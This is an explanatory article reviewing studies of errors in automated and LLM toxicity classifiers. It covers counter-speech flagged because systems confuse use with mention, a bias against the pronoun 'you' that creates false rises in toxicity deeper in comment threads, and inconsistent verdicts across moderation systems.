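To judge counter-speech, a system must distinguish using hateful words from mentioning them. Someone who asks "What do you mean by being forced fed?" is mentioning the words of a person who claimed that schools force a religion on children. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected hateful statements and replies that experts had written against them, then asked several systems which texts were hate speech.

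| System | Counter-speech flagged | Hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity attack | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20% | 37% |
| RoBERTa trained on hate speech | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

GPT-4 made fewer errors of both kinds than Perspective, so its advantage can't come only from a different threshold. But the test was small. The percentages are consistent with 90 counter-speech texts, of which GPT-4 flagged 8 and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 18.

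When asked directly whether hateful words were used or mentioned, GPT-4 mistook 20% of the mentions for uses. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the counter-speech on which it had made that mistake and 4.5% of the rest. These two rates cover replies to misinformation as well as to hate. The difference fits the researchers' explanation that confusing use with mention causes the false positives, although a text that is hard to interpret could also cause both errors separately.

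Gligorić and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to distinguish using hateful language from quoting it, gave it examples, and told it to reason step by step. The share of counter-speech it flagged as hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. Teaching a trained classifier the same distinction would take new labelled data. The researchers warn that people could exploit the exception for quotations by presenting hate as a quotation.

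Some models newer than GPT-4, which was released in 2023, still have the problem. In 2026, for example, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made errors on HateCheck's counter-speech.

### The word "you"

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance found that seven language models shared a bias involving the inoffensive word "you". They used 1.25 million news comments from the Civil Comments archive, arranged in their reply threads. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human raters had called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B labelled the whole collection, and five other models labelled a 5% sample.

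Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" (or forms such as "your") and 51% of those with four or more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 17% and 52%. For a single human rater, compared with the majority of the other raters, the rates were 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic but not "I recommend they also read this awesome article".

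Comments with many "you"s may also differ in other ways, so Yue and Vance used a program to replace "you" with "they" in about 24,000 comments. Among non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words, Haiku's flag rate fell by 12 percentage points. The pronouns themselves seem to account for roughly a third of the gap between 12% and 51%, and the rest presumably comes from other features of these comments, such as open disagreement. Replacing "they" with "you" raised the flag rate from 10% to 15% on clearly harmless replies deep in a thread.

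Nobody rated the edited comments, and a few of Haiku's supposed mistakes are debatable. "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" counts as harmless because none of its raters objected, but many readers would call it an insult. Such cases can't explain the whole pattern, since the article recommendation is plainly friendly.

### How "you" makes threads look worse

This bias matters especially to researchers who study whether discussions become more toxic as people reply to one another. People address each other more often deeper in a thread. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of opening comments contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of comments at least six replies down. A judge that overrates the toxicity of comments containing "you" will therefore flag a larger share of deep comments even if they are no more toxic.

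The share of comments labeled toxic rose by 0.93 percentage points with each deeper level of replies when Haiku did the labeling, but fell by 0.12 points when humans did. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the difference between the two trends disappeared. Replacing "you" with "they" removed about two thirds of the difference.

Showing Haiku the parent comment, so that it could tell who "you" was, made the problem worse. Among replies, the gap between Haiku's trend and the human one grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. With the parent comment shown, replacing the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of the false rise among replies where at least one of the two comments addressed someone, so Haiku was responding to more than the pronouns.

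The remaining rise was concentrated in pairs where both comments addressed someone. Haiku flagged 36% of the non-toxic replies in these pairs at the first level and 50% at the fifth level or deeper. A long back-and-forth between two people can look like a quarrel, and Haiku may have treated the exchange as a sign of toxicity. The experiment doesn't show which part of the exchange caused the flags.

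Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic did not help either. It slightly increased the false rise, and letting the model reason at length before answering increased it from about 1.2 to 2.1 points. Explaining the difference between use and mention had helped GPT-4, so the effect of an instruction has to be measured each time.

### Why agreement with people does not reveal it

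Researchers usually check an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. That check counts the errors but ignores where in the thread they occur. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth *d* from 0 to 6. A judge catches 80% of them, but also flags 5% of the harmless comments at depth 0 and one percentage point more at each further level. The share it flags is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.01*d*) = 0.125 + 0.009*d*

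The judge's results show a rise of 0.9 points per level on a forum with no actual rise. Yet its agreement with the human labels is 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance, which many researchers would accept. Yue and Vance proved that even a judge with an agreement of 0.9 that flags as many news comments as the raters do could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

The standard correction for a judge's overall error rates divides the trend by the judge's recall minus its false-positive rate. This works if errors are equally common at every depth. But for Haiku, the correction more than doubles the false rise, to 2.02 points per level, because the divisor is about 0.46.

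The bias can also mislead researchers who only want to compare websites. For 74 pairs of news sites in the archive, the human labels clearly show which site has more toxic comments. Haiku reversed the order in 16 of those pairs.

### Testing the finding

Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, about three times as many as the raters did. If mild rudeness is more common deep in threads, this lower threshold alone could explain the rise with depth. Yue and Vance tested this by selecting the comments with the largest shares of toxic votes from the raters, taking as many as Haiku had flagged. These comments still became slightly less common with depth, so a stricter reading of the human votes does not produce the rise.

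They also made all seven models flag only as many comments as the raters did. The table gives each model's agreement with the human labels and how many points per level its trend exceeded the human one. It also gives how many times as often each model flagged non-toxic comments with four or more "you"s as those with none.

| Model | Agreement | Ratio for "you" | False rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | 4.3 | +0.49 |
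| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | 5.1 | +0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 5.0 | +0.26 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 3.3 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | 3.6 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.24 | 4.0 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 3.3 | +0.19 |

All seven models still flagged comments with many "you"s far more often, but the false rise was much smaller, and Gemma had none. The two Claude models agreed best with people but also distorted the trend most. Haiku's rise fell to about a third of its size on the same sample. This was mostly because the researchers had asked it for a rating from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition instead of a choice among four answers, so a study's result can depend on the format of the question.

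The original raters judged each comment alone, so they might have missed hostility that depends on the parent comment. Xenos and colleagues collected ratings of about 9,900 of the replies from people who saw the parent. With those ratings, toxicity again fell slightly with depth, by 0.13 points per level. With labels from Haiku, which was given the same parents, it rose by 1.92 points per level. This comparison is less precise than the main one because the raters who saw the parent called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, but it doesn't support the idea that Haiku detected something the original raters could not.

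The finding is less certain beyond news comments. Haiku was asked to flag comments from Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia using each collection's own category, such as hate speech or personal attacks. It flagged harmless comments containing "you" 3 to 8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without it, which was usually too small a difference to create a false rise. In conversations between people and chatbots, "you" made no clear difference. All the texts were in English, and the only commercial models tested were from Anthropic, which has since released newer ones.

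Yue and Vance recommend using the LLM to choose which comments people should label, then estimating the trend from the human labels. In simulations, about a thousand well-chosen labels were usually enough to rule out the rise estimated using Haiku.

### Seven systems, the same sentences

Many sites used Perspective, so they relied on the same company's model even if they chose different thresholds. If they now switch to different LLM judges, the same comment may be judged acceptable on one site and hateful on another. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured such differences with more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. They tested Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

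The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's averaged 0.94 again. These gaps exaggerate how much the systems disagree because their scales differ. A system that scores a sentence 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdict as one that scores it 0.95 with a threshold of 0.9. Fasching and Lelkes inferred thresholds of about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral from the services' verdicts.

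Different scales can't explain all the disagreements. For positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 and OpenAI's gave 0.03. For sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", with slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.86 to 1.00 and OpenAI's service gave scores from 0.02 to 0.14.

The second kind of sentence could reasonably be judged toxic or non-toxic. The slur is insulting whatever the rest of the sentence says, but the speaker might be reclaiming it. The study has no human ratings to settle such cases, so it measures inconsistency rather than error. The sentences are also simpler than real posts, and all four general models now have successors.

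Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, and a shared policy might reduce the disagreement. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 Bluesky's full policy, the two models usually chose the same label. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had moderated and higher on the other posts. But Gemma 4 often labelled a post rude when Qwen3.5 labelled it safe. When asked for reasons, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions to it.

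### Old errors and new ones

Some of these are the same vocabulary errors that classifiers made in 2017. In the study by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 flagged 12% of counter-speech defending Jewish people but less than 1% of counter-speech defending migrants, so the name of the group still seems to affect the verdict. Mistral's service gave the highest scores to praise for a hated group, much as older classifiers reacted to identity terms. The bias against "you" also has a precedent in the open classifier Detoxify, which flagged harmless comments with four or more "you"s 3.2 times as often as those with none, nearly the same ratio as for Qwen2.5-7B.

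But the effect of "you" varied with where a comment appeared in a thread. Removing the word lowered Haiku's flag rate by 8.9 percentage points on clearly harmless replies deep in a thread and by only 2.9 points on comments that opened one. Both groups contained about two second-person words per comment, and Haiku saw each comment without its thread. Deep in a thread, "you" usually refers to the person being answered, and Haiku apparently responded to that use of the word. In the 2018 test, by contrast, a curse word had nearly the same effect on four different friendly sentences. Haiku's error therefore seems to involve a more sophisticated reading of the sentence than the older classifiers could perform.

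It is also harder to notice. Anyone who typed a friendly sentence with a curse word into Perspective could see the score rise sharply. Adding "you" changed Haiku's verdict on only about one in twenty harmless comments, so a person trying a few sentences would probably miss the effect. Across a million comments, though, it was enough to reverse a trend. The cause is also harder to find, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's training data. Jigsaw's researchers could count how often "gay" appeared in toxic training comments, but outsiders can't do the same for "you".
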